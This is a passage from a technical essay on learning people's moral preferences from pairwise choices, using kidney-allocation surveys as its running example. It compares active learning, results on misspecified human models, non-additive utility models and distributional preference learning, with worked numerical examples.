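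Both methods also avoid questions that seem to have obvious answers. The expected information from a question cannot exceed the uncertainty in the predicted answer, which is only 0.14 bits if the model gives one patient a 98% chance of being chosen. The learner is therefore unlikely to ask such a question, even if the person would choose the other patient and the answer would reveal a serious error.

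An active learner can still choose useful questions when its model is wrong. The model fitted to the young-patient chooser's first survey reversed one preference, but its prediction for that pair was fairly close to even, at 61%, so an active learner would soon ask about it. Random questions from the same survey would rarely include that pair.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, provide a more general account. They split the average squared error of a wrong model into three parts:

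- the error of the best function in the model class, which no choice of questions can reduce
- the average squared gap between that function and the learned one
- a term that is positive if these two errors tend to point in the same direction, and negative if they tend to cancel

For example, suppose a hospital applies the model from the young-patient chooser's first survey to a population in which all four kinds of patient are equally common. The average squared error of the predicted ratings is 0.67. The best additive model for this population would have an error of 0.25, and the remaining 0.42 comes from the first survey's unusual mix of patients. The third part of the error is zero, as Tang and colleagues note for linear regression under the usual conditions, but it can matter for nonlinear models such as the Bradley–Terry rule.

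They also prove an upper bound, which builds on earlier work by Amortila and colleagues. Its main part is the square of the best function's largest error, multiplied by the largest ratio of a case's frequency in use to its frequency in the survey. In the example, the largest error is 0.5. Old patients with dependents make up 25% of the population but only 1% of the survey, so the ratio is 25 and the result is 6.25. That is more than nine times the actual error, and even predicting the average rating for every patient would have an error of only 1.5. The bound is useful for showing that the danger comes from cases that are rare in the survey, but I would not use it to estimate the size of the error.

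Tang and colleagues propose choosing questions that are informative, resemble the cases the model will be used on, and tend to offset the model's error. In their experiments, this worked better than choosing questions for informativeness alone, resemblance alone, or the two together. Their theory concerns numerical outcomes, so it does not apply directly to forced choices between patients.

Recent studies of language models, which companies train on people's choices between pairs of responses, disagree about how much active learning helps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with a method that first looks for uncertainty in the language model and then filters pairs by the gap in their predicted scores. It found random selection hard to beat when both had the same budget. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its method consistently predicted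 choices in a public dataset better than the alternatives. Asking about the most uncertain pairs did worse at first but caught up later. These datasets pool many people's answers, so they are weak evidence about a survey that asks one person 50 questions.

### When answers change or vary

Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some narrowed their attention to one attribute, some widened it from one to all, and some adopted entirely new weights. With five attributes, the Bayesian method recovered well. After an early switch to the most important attribute alone, it overtook random questions within about 10 comparisons. The study's clearest case of harm from active learning came with ten attributes and a late change. Both active methods often did no better than random questions, or did worse, because they kept choosing questions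 based on outdated answers.

The effect of noise depended on its source. When the simulated people had fixed weights but added random error to each utility difference, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise. When they drew slightly different weights for every question, active learning had almost no advantage at any level of noise. This may be because varying weights produce more noise when the patients differ more. The Bayesian method assumes that the noise is the same for every pair, so it may favour pairs with large differences without allowing for the extra noise.

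### Small errors in the model of a person

Other researchers have studied the broader case of robots and AI systems that infer a person's goal from behaviour. The goal is usually a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, like a utility function. The system also needs a model of how the person acts on that goal, such as the Bradley–Terry rule in a kidney survey.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in this model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose true goal differs from the inferred one by more than half the largest possible squared distance between any two goals.

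In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the learner observes a single choice. If the person has one particular kind of goal, numbers in a tiny interval around the observed number are a billion times more likely than the model assumes. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts. But the observed choice is overwhelming evidence for that kind of goal, and the learner misses this evidence because it relies on the model.

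Hong and colleagues regard this construction as adversarial and unlikely in practice. It also requires a continuous range of actions, because it places a huge change in probability within a narrow interval. It therefore cannot be applied to a choice between two patients.

Their positive result is that the squared error in the goal is at most proportional to the error in the model, provided that the log-likelihood curves downward steeply enough as the goal changes. With unlimited data, the reasoning is short. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the learner's model gives to the person's actions if the goal is θ. The learner picks the goal θ̃ that maximises L, while the true goal is θ*. If L curves downward at a rate of at least *c* in every direction, then

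L(θ̃) − L(θ*) ≥ (*c*/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ*‖²

No model can predict the person's actions better on average than the person's true probabilities do. The left side is therefore at most D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's probabilities at the true goal. Combining the two gives

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ 2D/*c*

We can test the bound on the hidden yes-or-no attribute from the previous section. When patient A was ahead by 1 on the visible attributes, the hidden attribute lowered A's chance from 73% to 61%, and the learner inferred a lead of only 0.45. If the lead came from one attribute with a difference of 1 and a true weight of 1, the squared error in the weight is 0.30. D is about 0.034 and *c* is about 0.197, so the bound is 0.35.

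The bound is close to the actual error here, but that error is large. The model's probability was off by 12 percentage points and the weight by 55%. Because the bound is on the squared distance, D must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the largest possible distance.

Hong and colleagues' formal condition is stricter than the one in this derivation because it requires the curvature for every action. A comparison between two patients with the same waiting time gives no information about the weight on waiting, so a kidney survey with several attributes fails that condition. The averaged version can still hold if the questions are varied enough. More fundamentally, both results assume that the person has a true goal of the form the learner fits. Someone with an additive utility function and a hidden attribute does have true weights on the visible attributes, but the young-patient chooser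 has no single true weight on dependents, so these theorems can't be used to determine how wrong the learned weight is.

In simulated navigation tasks and a moon-landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the learner's model led to small errors in the inferred goal. They also trained a policy to imitate 10 human players and used it as the true behaviour. As they mixed more of this policy into the learner's model, the inferred goal became more accurate. This result is encouraging, but mixing in the true behaviour is an unusually favourable way to improve a model, and the goal in each task was a single number.

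### Which wrong assumptions do the most harm

Other things about an error matter besides its size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person had.

Suppose a learner infers a doctor's preferences from records of her past decisions. The doctor favours younger patients, so when the only medically compatible patients were 70 and 75 years old, she chose the 70-year-old. The learner's records omit the 75-year-old and wrongly list patients aged 30 and 50 as available. The doctor seems to have picked the oldest of three patients, so the learner infers the opposite of her actual preference.

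Freedman, Shah and Dragan simulated mistakes of this kind in four small navigation tasks, with 24 cases of each type. Regret is the reward lost because the learner assumed the wrong options, so it is negative if the mistake helped.

| Did the person have the best option? | Options the learner assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's options and others | −0.04 |
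| Yes | Some of the person's options and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's options and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's options and others | 2.059 |

The doctor's case belongs in the last row, which has by far the highest average regret. A few extreme cases account for much of that average. The standard deviation was 6.4 and the largest regret was 24.7, but the median was zero for every type of mistake. The study is therefore stronger evidence that this type of mistake can be catastrophic than it is of how bad such mistakes usually are.

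The first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman, Shah and Dragan prove that this must happen when the person would choose the same option from either set and each set is equally likely to be mistaken for the other. The result applies to the average over mistakes in both directions, but real mistakes may mostly go one way. When Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, the regret was 0.666.

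A pairwise survey largely avoids this problem because both patients are on the screen. This is an advantage over learning from hospital records, which may not include the reason a patient was passed over.

A learner that assumes the wrong kind of decision-maker can also do worse than one that learns nothing. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness. The learner assumed that these people were rational apart from random noise. In one set of tasks with 64 possible goals, its inferences were sometimes so confidently wrong that it would have done better to keep its initial beliefs.

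In many of their simulations, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Similarly, if a researcher took the best additive model of the young-patient chooser in a balanced survey, added the product of youth and dependents with a fixed weight of 1, half its true value, and refitted the rest of the model, the average squared error would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06. Any weight between 0 and 4 would give a smaller error than leaving the interaction out.

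## Models that drop additivity, and what they gain

The alternatives to an additive model differ mainly in how many kinds of interaction between attributes they allow. A researcher who adds one interaction term, such as the product of youth and dependents, has to guess which two attributes interact. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and nobody knows in advance which of them matter. Models that allow more kinds of interaction need more answers, because there are more numbers to estimate.

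### Products and groups

The most direct alternative keeps the linear terms and adds a weight for every pair of attributes:

*u*(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

For ten attributes this makes 10 + 45 = 55 weights. The formula fits the young-patient chooser exactly, with a weight of 1 on youth, 0 on dependents and 2 on their product. The learner has to multiply the attributes within each patient before subtracting one patient from the other. Many linear learners use only the differences between the patients, so they cannot do this.

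A cheaper option is to let a single number control every interaction. Keeney's two-attribute formula, *u* = *a* + *b* + *k*·*ab*, can also be written as 1 + *ku* = (1 + *ka*)(1 + *kb*). Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) extends this to any number of attributes:

1 + *k*·*u*(x) = [1 + *k*·*u*₁(x₁)] × [1 + *k*·*u*₂(x₂)] × … × [1 + *k*·*u*_d(x_d)]

This multiplicative form, which reduces to the additive form when *k* = 0, follows if a person's ranking of gambles on any group of attributes never depends on the fixed values of the others. It needs only one more number than the additive model, but it restricts how attributes can interact. If *k* is positive and every attribute favours the patient, all pairs of attributes strengthen each other. The form therefore cannot describe someone for whom youth makes dependents matter more and waiting time matter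 less.

If every factor is positive, taking logarithms removes the interactions in a multiplicative model, so the model improves on the additive form only for gambles or noisy choices.

Generalized additive independence lets the researcher choose which attributes may interact. The utility is a sum over groups of attributes, and the groups can overlap:

*u*(x) = *u*₁(group 1) + *u*₂(group 2) + … + *u*_m(group *m*)

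For example, one term might depend on age and dependents, another on dependents and waiting time, and a third only on drinking. A person passes the gamble test for groups if they are indifferent between any two gambles that give the same joint probabilities for the attributes in each group. The additive model is the case in which every group has one attribute. Putting all the attributes in a single group imposes no restriction.

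The table shows how many numbers a learner would have to estimate for ten attributes with three possible values each.

| Model | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Linear | 10 |
| Additive, with a free value for each level | 20 |
| Multiplicative | 21 |
| One group of three attributes, the rest separate | 40 |
| One attribute changes the effects of the other nine | 56 |
| Every pair can interact | 200 |
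| No restriction | 59,048 |

Most of the extra numbers a non-additive model needs are there because the researcher doesn't know which attributes interact. A researcher who knows that only age changes the effects of other attributes needs 56 numbers, while one who has to allow for interactions between every pair needs 200.

### Rewarding combinations

The Choquet integral gives a value to each *set* of attributes, so that a patient who does well on two attributes together can earn more or less than the two values added up. Every attribute first needs a score on a common scale, say from 0 to 1. Let μ(S) be the value of doing well on the attributes in set S, with μ equal to 1 for the full set and never falling when an attribute joins the set. If s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s_d are the patient's scores in rising order, the total is

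s₁·μ(all attributes) + (s₂ − s₁)·μ(all but the lowest) + … + (s_d − s_{d−1})·μ(the highest alone)

Suppose dependents alone have a value of 0.2, waiting time alone has 0.3, and both together have 1. Patient A scores 0.9 on dependents and 0.4 on waiting time. Both scores reach 0.4, which contributes 0.4 × 1. The dependents score is 0.5 higher than that, which contributes 0.5 × 0.2, so A's total is 0.5. Patient B scores 0.6 on both attributes, for a total of 0.6, and ranks higher than A despite having a lower average score.

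The weighted sum is the special case in which each set's value is the sum of its members' values. If every incomplete set has a value of 0, the total is the patient's lowest score. The young-patient chooser also fits, up to a factor of 3, with values of 1/3 for youth, 0 for dependents and 1 for both.

With ten attributes, the learner must estimate 1,022 set values, or 54 in a restricted version that allows only pairs to interact. It must also put the attributes on a common scale. For example, it has to estimate how long a wait is as good as two dependents before it can determine which of a patient's scores is lower, and choices provide only indirect evidence of this.

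### Rankings that depend on context

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, use rankings instead of numbers. Each attribute has a table that ranks its values, and the ranking can depend on other attributes. For the young-patient chooser, the table for age ranks young above old. The table for dependents ranks "any" above "none" if the patient is young and ranks them equally if the patient is old. One patient ranks above another if you can turn the first patient's attributes into the second's by changing one at a time, each time to a lower-ranked value.

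Such a network shows which preferences depend on which attributes, but it contains no trade-offs. If the chooser also favours longer waits, the network does not rank a young patient with a short wait against an old patient with a long one. This may accurately describe someone who cannot compare the two patients, but it does not predict whom they would choose if forced to. Checking whether one case ranks above another can also be computationally hard, though finding the best case is easy when the dependencies do not form a loop.

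In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) extend CP-nets to moral judgments about cutting in line. They analysed answers from 301 people, each of whom judged cases set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. The 25 cases differed in the reason for cutting. Participants also estimated the consequences, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be and what would happen if everyone felt free to cut.

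Their model, a SEP-net, has three layers. Scenario variables, such as the location and the reason, influence evaluation variables, such as the harm to the line, and both can influence the judgment. For each evaluation question, the model learns a separate rule for every location and reason. It then predicts the judgment by something close to a majority vote of these rules. The same estimate of harm can therefore affect the judgment differently at the airport than at the deli.

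Two versions of the SEP-net predicted judgments slightly better than XGBoost, a strong general-purpose method that combines many decision trees. This is weak evidence against additivity, because none of the four comparison models was a simple additive one and all four used default settings. Awad and colleagues also used the full dataset to decide which variables to connect, then tested predictions on parts of the same data. A model with a separate rule for each reason also has no rule for a reason missing from the data.

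### The two-stage model

Cousins and colleagues proposed a two-stage model that allows interactions but still gives each attribute its own readable curve. First, an "editing rule" converts each attribute's value into a score. The rule might ignore the attribute, apply a threshold or flatten out at high values, like the rules participants described in interviews. The model then adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals, for instance with the Bradley–Terry rule.

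Interactions enter through the first stage, because the editing rule for one attribute can depend on another, which they call the context. With a single context attribute *c*, the utility is

*u*(x) = *h*_c(x_c) + Σ *h*ᵢ(xᵢ, given x_c)

where the sum runs over the other attributes. If age is the context, the young-patient chooser has one rule for dependents among young patients (0 for none, 2 for any) and another among old patients (0 for both). In the terms used above, this is generalized additive independence with groups of two that all share one member.

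The two-stage model keeps three of the four axioms about choice probabilities described earlier. Under the fourth, which makes a model additive, the effects of two separate changes to a patient determine the effect of making both. The two-stage model requires this only for changes to attributes outside the context. For example, the separate effects of changing a patient's waiting time and drinking must still determine the effect of changing both, but this need not hold for age and dependents.

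One of the three conditions, that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs somewhere, cannot hold exactly in a survey, because a finite list of patients produces only a finite list of probabilities. More importantly, the three together imply that all the choices follow from a single utility function. The model can therefore represent interactions but not circular preferences, such as those that can arise when people ignore small differences. One of the paper's five simulated choosers illustrates this limit. It picked whichever patient was ahead on more attributes, a rule that can produce circular preferences, and it was the only chooser whose decisions the two-stage model did not predict better than logistic regression and a neural network.

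To fit the model to real people, Cousins and colleagues required every curve to move in only one direction. They tried each attribute as the context and kept the one that best predicted answers set aside for this purpose. They also added a small penalty for large differences between the curves for different context values, which pulls the model towards an additive one unless the answers support such differences.

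### Assuming only that more is never worse

Kitch and Shah assume only that raising one attribute, with the others unchanged, never lowers a case's rating. They don't specify a formula, so their model allows thresholds, diminishing returns and any interaction that makes an attribute matter more or less. It rules out interactions that reverse an attribute's direction, as when a long wait counts against a patient who turned down two suitable kidneys. In kidney surveys, the researcher would also have to know which direction each person considers better for each attribute, since people may disagree about some, such as work hours.

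On its own, this assumption leaves so much open that the learner would mistake noise for preference when ratings are few. Their algorithm therefore looks for two functions at once, a flexible function *f* that never falls and a linear function *g*, and minimises

average of (*f*(x) − rating)² + λ × average of (*f*(x) − *g*(x))²

The first average is over the ratings, and the second is over the different kinds of case among them. A larger λ penalizes departures from a linear model more heavily. When λ is zero, the fit depends only on the ratings, and when λ is infinite, *f* must be linear.

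For the young-patient chooser in a balanced survey, with an intermediate penalty (λ = 1) and plenty of ratings, *f* is halfway between the person's actual ratings and the best linear fit. The person rates a young patient with dependents 3 and the linear model predicts 2.5, so *f* gives 2.75.

The algorithm chooses λ by trial. It fits the functions to three quarters of the ratings for each of 20 penalties, including zero and infinity, and keeps the penalty that best predicts the remaining quarter. It then refits the model to all the ratings. For a kind of case that nobody rated, it uses the halfway point between the limits set by its neighbours. If cases that are no better on any attribute score at most 0.4, and cases at least as good on every attribute score at least 0.8, the unrated case gets 0.6. (If the chosen penalty is infinite, the algorithm uses the linear prediction instead.)

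Kitch and Shah prove that if the person's judgments are linear, this procedure does worse than linear regression by at most a constant factor, which grows slowly with the number of penalties tried. If the judgments are not linear, the error still shrinks to zero as ratings accumulate, provided every combination of attributes has some chance of appearing. But the guaranteed rate is slow when there are many attributes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error is proportional to *n*^(−1/*d*) for *n* ratings and *d* attributes, so halving the bound takes 4 times as many ratings with two attributes, 64 times as many with six and 1,024 times as many with ten. The actual error may fall faster than the bound.

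In the simulations described earlier, the algorithm and linear regression did about equally well for linear evaluators. For evaluators who went by the lower of two weighted scores, linear regression's error was about 1.2 times the algorithm's with 50 ratings and more than 13 times with 1,000.

### What the hotel and peer-review data add

Kitch and Shah also tested the algorithm on real ratings. Their largest comparison with linear regression used Tripadvisor reviews, in which people give a hotel one to five stars overall and on six criteria, including service, location and cleanliness. They split the prediction error into the part that no "never worse" function could have avoided on the test reviews and the rest, which they call reducible error.

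| 332,349 reviews from 2019 | Linear regression | Their algorithm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared prediction error | 0.245 | 0.217 | 11.6% |
| Reducible error | 0.041 | 0.013 | 69.1% |

Both reductions come from the same improvement of 0.028. It is large compared with the error a better model could remove, but small compared with the noise, which accounts for about 83% of linear regression's error. Measured in stars, the typical error falls only from about 0.49 to 0.47. For business, couples and family trips, the algorithm reduced prediction error by about 8% and reducible error by 54% to 61%.

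These figures come from a comparison with a linear model, so they do not isolate the gain from dropping *additivity*. The fitted function suggests that at least part of the gain comes from nonlinearity within single criteria. With the other criteria at three stars, going from one star to two for service raised the overall rating considerably, while going from four to five made almost no difference. An additive model with a separately fitted curve for each criterion could reproduce that pattern.

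The clearest evidence of an interaction comes from 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers rated presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall score from 0 to 10. In the fitted function, one more point on any criterion raised the overall score by about 0.4 if the other two were rated 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 if they were rated 3 or 4. The algorithm selected a penalty of zero, and the fully linear model predicted worst.

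This interaction might be removable, since stretching the upper end of the overall scale could produce the same pattern. The function also pools reviewers, so it could show an interaction that no individual reviewer has if those who give high marks on every criterion also use the overall scale differently. Neither hotel ratings nor paper reviews are moral choices, so these data show that the method works on real ratings, but not how often it is needed for moral preferences.

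### Whether additive models predict well enough

Many practitioners would say that dropping additivity is unnecessary because additive models already predict people's choices well. Results from the kidney data, which came from the study of moral stability discussed earlier, support them. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 15 people in one study (about 383 answers each) and 40 in another (about 330 each), training it on 70% of the person's answers and testing it on the rest. The table gives the average share of correct predictions.

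| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Five simulated choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For real participants, the two-stage model has almost no advantage over logistic regression. The difference of one percentage point is small compared with the standard deviation between people, which was about 5 points. The 4-point gain for simulated choosers cannot come from interactions, because the model did not allow them in that test.

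There may also have been little room for improvement, because these participants sometimes departed from their usual answers in ways no model can predict. In the Moral Machine data, too, a neural network barely outperformed an additive model.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that linear models can predict well even if nobody has fitted their weights to the data. Giving every variable the same weight is often good enough, as long as each one counts in the right direction.

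For example, suppose someone gives four attributes weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model weights them equally. If the attributes are independent and vary equally, the person's and the model's weighted totals have a correlation of 10/(√4 × √30) ≈ 0.91. By the arcsine formula from the simulations of hidden attributes, the model then predicts the person's choice in about 87% of random pairs. If the attributes have correlations of 0.5 with one another, this rises to about 94%, because a patient who is ahead on one attribute is usually ahead on the others.

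Dawes's point supports using additive models to predict decisions, but it undermines them as descriptions of how people decide. If very different weights give nearly the same predictions, successful predictions are weak evidence for any particular weights.

### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal weights

The young-patient chooser is an extreme case. Suppose this person compares each pair of the four kinds of patient equally often and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule. The best additive model gives youth a weight of about 1.8 and having dependents a weight of about 0.8. It ranks the patients as the person does, except that it breaks the tie between the two old patients.

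| Choice | Person's probability | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Young with dependents over young without | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Old with dependents over old without | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Young without dependents over old with | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Accuracy depends only on which patient a model predicts the person will choose. The additive model predicts the preferred patient whenever the person has a preference, and on the tied pair any guess is right half the time. It therefore predicts 79% of choices correctly, the same as a model with the person's true utility function, even though its weight on dependents is wrong for both young and old patients.

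Participant P4 in the smaller kidney study may be a real example. The patient profiles listed child dependents, decades of life gained, drinks per day and past serious crimes. Both the linear and the two-stage model indicated that dependents and drinking mattered most to P4 and that crimes hardly mattered. But according to the two-stage model, decades gained counted only if the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent counted for much more than the second. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's choices and the linear model 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance because each test set had only about 115 answers.

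Suppose P4 values a decade of life at 0.9 for a patient without dependents and at nothing for anyone else. About a third of the patients had no dependents, so if P4 had rated the patients, a linear model fitted by least squares would have given each decade a weight of 0.3. P4 would care a lot about the remaining years of patients without dependents and not at all about anyone else's, but a reader who saw only that weight would conclude that P4 cares a little about everyone's.

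The same gap matters when a hospital has to justify a decision. If two patients both have children, the linear model would favour the one who gains more years, and the justification would be the extra years. On the two-stage account, P4 does not regard the extra years as a reason in this case. One participant in the 2025 interviews objected to AI on similar grounds, saying "they don't think like a human".

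The linear weight could also mislead a hospital whose patients differ from those in the survey. If nearly all the hospital's patients had dependents, P4's choices would hardly depend on years gained, but the linear model would still score patients higher for gaining more years.

The simpler model is usually enough if the only goal is to predict further answers to the same survey. Kitch and Shah similarly suspect that linear regression may be adequate for predicting noisy ratings, and they suggest comparing its error with the unavoidable error before adopting a more complicated method.

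None of this shows that the two-stage account of P4 is correct. In the kidney studies, the procedure had to select a context attribute for every participant, so it could find an apparent interaction even in a person who simply adds. The penalty reduces this risk but does not remove it. Cousins and colleagues call their models "cognitively faithful", but the evidence for this in real people is mainly that the fitted rules resemble those that other participants described. They acknowledge that user studies still need to test whether people understand and trust the learned models.

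### When flexibility does harm

A flexible model can overfit, which means it learns chance patterns in a small set of answers. This seems to have happened with the real participants. The additive model with smooth curves can represent everything a linear model can, yet it predicted 3 to 5 percentage points fewer choices correctly. It did better than logistic regression on the simulated choosers, who really were nonlinear. Trees and neural networks may have done worse partly for another reason. The logistic model had a built-in rule that swapping the patients reverses the prediction, while those models seem to have had to learn this from the answers.

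With least squares, each extra weight adds roughly σ²/*n* to the average squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise and *n* the number of ratings. Suppose a survey has ten yes-or-no attributes in equal proportions and a noise variance of 1. Leaving out the product of youth and dependents raises the average squared error of the young-patient chooser's model by 0.25. Adding only that product reduces the error even with very few ratings. A researcher who doesn't know which product matters and includes all 45 adds about 45/*n* to the error, so they need more than about 180 ratings to get a net reduction. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because the approximation underestimates the added error when there are many weights relative to the number of ratings.

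Many moral surveys collect fewer answers than that from each person. If a person's judgments involve no interactions, the 45 extra weights only make the model worse. This is a good reason for the restrictions in both recent proposals, such as a single context attribute or a penalty for departing from linearity. It is also a reason to doubt an interaction that appears in one person's fitted model but has not passed a separate test.

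### Questions that separate the models

A simple improvement is to score models on the probabilities they assign as well as on which patient they predict will be chosen. In the example where both models are equally accurate, the average log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice) is 0.48 for the additive model and 0.43 for the true one. With about 80 answers spread evenly over the six pairs, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

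Detecting the interaction takes fewer answers if the questions are chosen for that purpose. The models' predictions differ most for pairs of patients who differ only in dependents, when both are young or both are old. The additive model predicts 0.70 in both cases, while the person's probabilities are 0.88 for the young pair and 0.50 for the old pair. About 27 answers to each kind of question, or 54 in total, would give the same chance of detecting the interaction. Random questions would rarely include such pairs, because with ten yes-or-no attributes only about one random pair in a thousand differs in dependents and nothing else.

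The researcher can avoid asking an identical question 27 times by varying the attributes that the two patients share, such as a long wait for both. Shared attributes cancel in an additive model, so any consistent effect they have on the choices is further evidence against the model. The second Moral Machine experiment used the same idea by adding an adult to both sides.

The decisive question for P4 would compare two patients who each have one child, drink equally and have the same criminal record, but one would gain one decade of life and the other three. The linear model predicts a preference for the patient who gains more, while the two-stage model predicts near indifference. A researcher could fit both models to P4's first sessions, write down their predictions, and then ask such questions in a later session.

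Another test is to hold back a whole type of comparison instead of a random sample of answers. For example, a researcher could fit the models to comparisons in which at least one patient has no dependents, then test them on comparisons in which both patients have some. This is closer to the situation of a hospital whose patients differ from those in the survey. It can also expose a flexible model that has only memorised the common cases, because its predictions for the new ones depend entirely on its assumptions.

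Even a clear result can mislead if the survey omits an attribute the person uses, because the omitted attribute can produce an apparent interaction, as age did in the earlier example with waiting time. Fixing this requires finding the missing attribute, and no way of combining the listed attributes can identify it.

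## Ways to handle missing information and unsettled preferences

The simplest way to find an attribute missing from a survey is to ask people what matters to them before they see any patients, as Freedman and colleagues did when they planned their kidney survey. In the 2025 interviews, Keswani and colleagues asked which attributes should count and which should not. Almost all of the 20 participants ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without prompting. A researcher can learn from such answers which attributes a model must not use, even if they would improve its predictions.

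### Collecting reasons and stating assumed facts

Participants' reasons can show that one attribute stands for two considerations. Some interview participants wanted to know about past drinking or smoking because it might predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings were responsible for the result. In a survey that lists only drinks per day, both groups would put a negative weight on drinking. But they would probably disagree about a patient who once drank heavily and has been sober for five years, so the profiles should also describe current drinking.

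Interviews are an expensive way to collect reasons. Keswani and colleagues paid each participant at least $20 and got answers to only three comparisons. They suggest adding short interviews to ordinary surveys.

Researchers can also prevent participants from guessing missing facts. In the earlier example, a participant guessed patients' ages from whether they had dependents, which raised the learned weight on dependents from 0.3 to 0.7. If the profiles state age and vary it independently, the weight returns to 0.3 and the learner can also estimate a weight for age. Telling participants that every patient is 50 is simpler and also gives 0.3, but it doesn't show how age affects choices, and the result may hold only for 50-year-olds. For the young-patient chooser, for example, a survey that fixed age at 30 would give dependents a weight of 2, and one that fixed it at 70 would give 0.

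Every stated fact makes the profile longer, which may make people less consistent. In their 2026 study of repeated answers, Keswani and colleagues found that people whose fitted models used more attributes gave less stable answers. They measured the number of attributes in use by entropy, and their regression associates a rise from 0.69 (two equally important attributes) to 2.08 (eight) with a drop of about 16 percentage points in consistency. But everyone in the study saw eight attributes, so the result doesn't show that longer profiles cause inconsistency. Inconsistency could also cause the higher entropy, because erratic answers can make a fitted model spread its weight over more attributes.

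One compromise is to show each person only the attributes they named. However, people do not always know in advance what they will care about, as with the participant who first dismissed work hours and later used them. A researcher could therefore repeat the open question after a hard comparison, asking what else the person would like to know.

### Detecting that something is missing

Researchers can also look for signs of a missing attribute in the choices themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. In one version, the learner estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option and predicts

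P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. The learner picks the means and spreads that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose many people compare three patients:

| Comparison | Share who choose the first patient |
|---|---|
| B or A | 92% |
| C or A | 74% |
| B or C | 50% |

A Bradley–Terry model cannot fit these shares because the even split between B and C requires equal scores, which would mean that both beat A equally often. The distributional model fits all three shares with means of 0, 2 and 2 for A, B and C, and spreads of 1, 1 and 3. The large spread for C suggests that people's views of C depend on information the learner doesn't have, such as what kind of crime C committed.

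A summary measure, r², gives the share of the variation in utility that the listed attributes explain:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the squared spreads)

It is about 0.2 for these three patients. A value near 1 would mean that little is hidden.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. For options of 0.8 or more, a hidden coin toss set the utility to either twice the number or zero. The method correctly gave a wide spread only to the options affected by the coin toss.

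They then used a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. In half of the comparisons, people chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The learner's data did not show which criterion people had used. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values, gave lower figures but the same pattern.

| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², fixed list of values |
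|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, unlabelled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The mixture lowered r² in both versions, but a single value is hard to interpret. A value of 0.53 came from one clear question in one version and from a mixture of two in the other. The researchers could recognise the drop because they had separate data for each question, which a kidney researcher with an unknown missing attribute would not have. A low r² may also mean only that people answered inconsistently.

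The spread can also make decisions more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the utility that each should exceed 99% of the time. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, an ordinary model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Cautious ranking reduced this to 20.3% with the first version and 13.4% with the second, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to about 66%. The improvement depended on this caution, because the same two models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked responses by mean utility (30.5% and 32.1%).

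This kind of caution suits a chatbot, which can always refuse to answer. In kidney allocation, someone has to receive the kidney, and the same rule would lower a patient's priority just because people disagree about that patient.

Later work has mostly extended the method. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) sort the newer models into three groups: those that estimate a mean and a spread, those that use categories, and those that combine several models. They also prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the estimates, because doubling every mean and spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The undetermined scale does not affect r² or the cautious ranking, but it prevents researchers from directly comparing the spreads from two separately fitted models.

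Their solution is to ask about single options as well as pairs. In the kidney example, people might say whether a patient is at least an acceptable candidate or a strong one. Suppose the thresholds for these ratings are 0 and 1 on the utility scale. If 84% of people call a patient at least acceptable and 50% call the patient strong, the mean is 1 and the spread is 1. If only 69% call the patient at least acceptable and 50% still say strong, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

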